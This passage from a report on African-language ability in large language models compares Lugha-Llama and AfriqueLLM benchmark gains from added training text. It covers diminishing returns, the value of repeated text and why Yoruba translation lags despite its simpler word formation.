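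Lugha-Llama's low score on AfroBench-Lite, by contrast, is weak evidence of how much the added African-language text helped. The model averaged 21.0 for African languages on that benchmark, where the standard prompts contain no worked examples. With examples, it averaged 45.9 on the same seven tests in *AfriqueLLM*, 10.6 points above its base model. The two averages cover different languages and use different translation measures, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. The added text did not make Lugha-Llama forget how to follow instructions either, because Buzaaba and colleagues started from a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow them.

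### How much each addition brings

If scarce data causes the low scores, adding more text should raise them further, though each addition should help less than the one before. The best test would be to train copies of one model on, say, 10 million, 100 million and a billion tokens of each language.

Lugha-Llama and the adapted Llama from *AfriqueLLM* allow a rough comparison, because both started from Llama 3.1 8B. On the languages that *AfriqueLLM* covers, the base model scored 35.3, Lugha-Llama scored 45.9 after training on 10 billion tokens, and the *AfriqueLLM* model scored 49.4 after about 25 billion. The first 10 billion tokens therefore came with a gain of 10.6 points, and the next 15 billion or so with a gain of 3.5. Gains are expected to shrink as more text is added, but the two training mixtures also differ in content.

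Repeated text complicates any such curve. Longpre and colleagues estimate how much fresh text it is worth. If a language has U distinct tokens and the model reads D tokens in all, with D larger than U, then

effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

where λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If λ were 0.5, reading the 93 million tokens of Oromo four times would be worth about 238 million fresh tokens, and no number of repeats would be worth more than 279 million. Collecting new text has no such ceiling.

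Text in other languages also matters. In models trained on several languages, a formula based only on text in the test language accounted for 70% of the variation in loss. Adding a term for all the other text raised this to 98%.

Other multilingual scaling studies offer little help for African languages so far. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports good fits for English, French, German and Korean. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) reports that its predictions are less accurate below 25 billion training tokens, because the effects of languages on one another are unstable when data is limited. The whole *AfriqueLLM* training run used about 25 billion tokens.

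Agglutinative languages do not seem to improve more slowly when text is added. In Qwen 3 8B, agglutinative Zulu gained 30.6 points and Yoruba, which has few prefixes or suffixes, gained 30.2 from almost the same starting score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 18.1 and 17.9. After training, the average for five agglutinative languages (Kinyarwanda, Shona, Southern Sotho, Xhosa and Zulu) was within 1.5 points of the average for Yoruba and Hausa, which also has few prefixes or suffixes, in all five models with results by language. However, training on one Bantu language may have helped the others, and equal numbers of tokens do not guarantee equal content.

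### What a gain leaves open

A harder language can gain at least as much from new text as an easier one. The table compares English, using the learning curve from the first section, with the imaginary harder language, whose excess loss is always 1.5 times as large. It shows the excess loss as each language goes from 100 million to a billion tokens.

| | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | Improvement |
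|---|---|---|---|
| English curve | 2.00 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| Harder language | 2.99 | 1.16 | 1.83 |

Comparing final scores after equal amounts of text is safer than comparing improvements, because the harder language improves more but still scores worse. Its larger improvement could be mistaken for evidence that scarcity was its whole problem. Slower gains would indicate difficulty only if the language's curve had a lower exponent β.

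By that standard, Zulu and Yoruba are level on average, but not in every skill. *AfriqueLLM* tested translation of health documents, scored from 0 to 100 by matching characters against a reference translation. After training on a billion tokens of each language, Qwen 3 14B scored 68.2 from English into Zulu and only 47.4 into Yoruba. Into English, it scored 76.1 from Zulu and 70.8 from Yoruba. The model was 21 points worse at writing Yoruba, even though Yoruba has far simpler word formation than Zulu.

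Yoruba's tone marks are again a likely reason, and one result suggests that the web text is the problem. The team also tested a Llama 3.1 8B that had trained on about 800 translated health documents per language pair instead of the large web collection. When translating from English, it did 10 to 21 points worse than the team's Llama in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, but 4 points better in Yoruba. It may have learned more about where the marks go from a few hundred carefully spelled documents than the team's Llama did from a billion tokens in which many writers leave them out.
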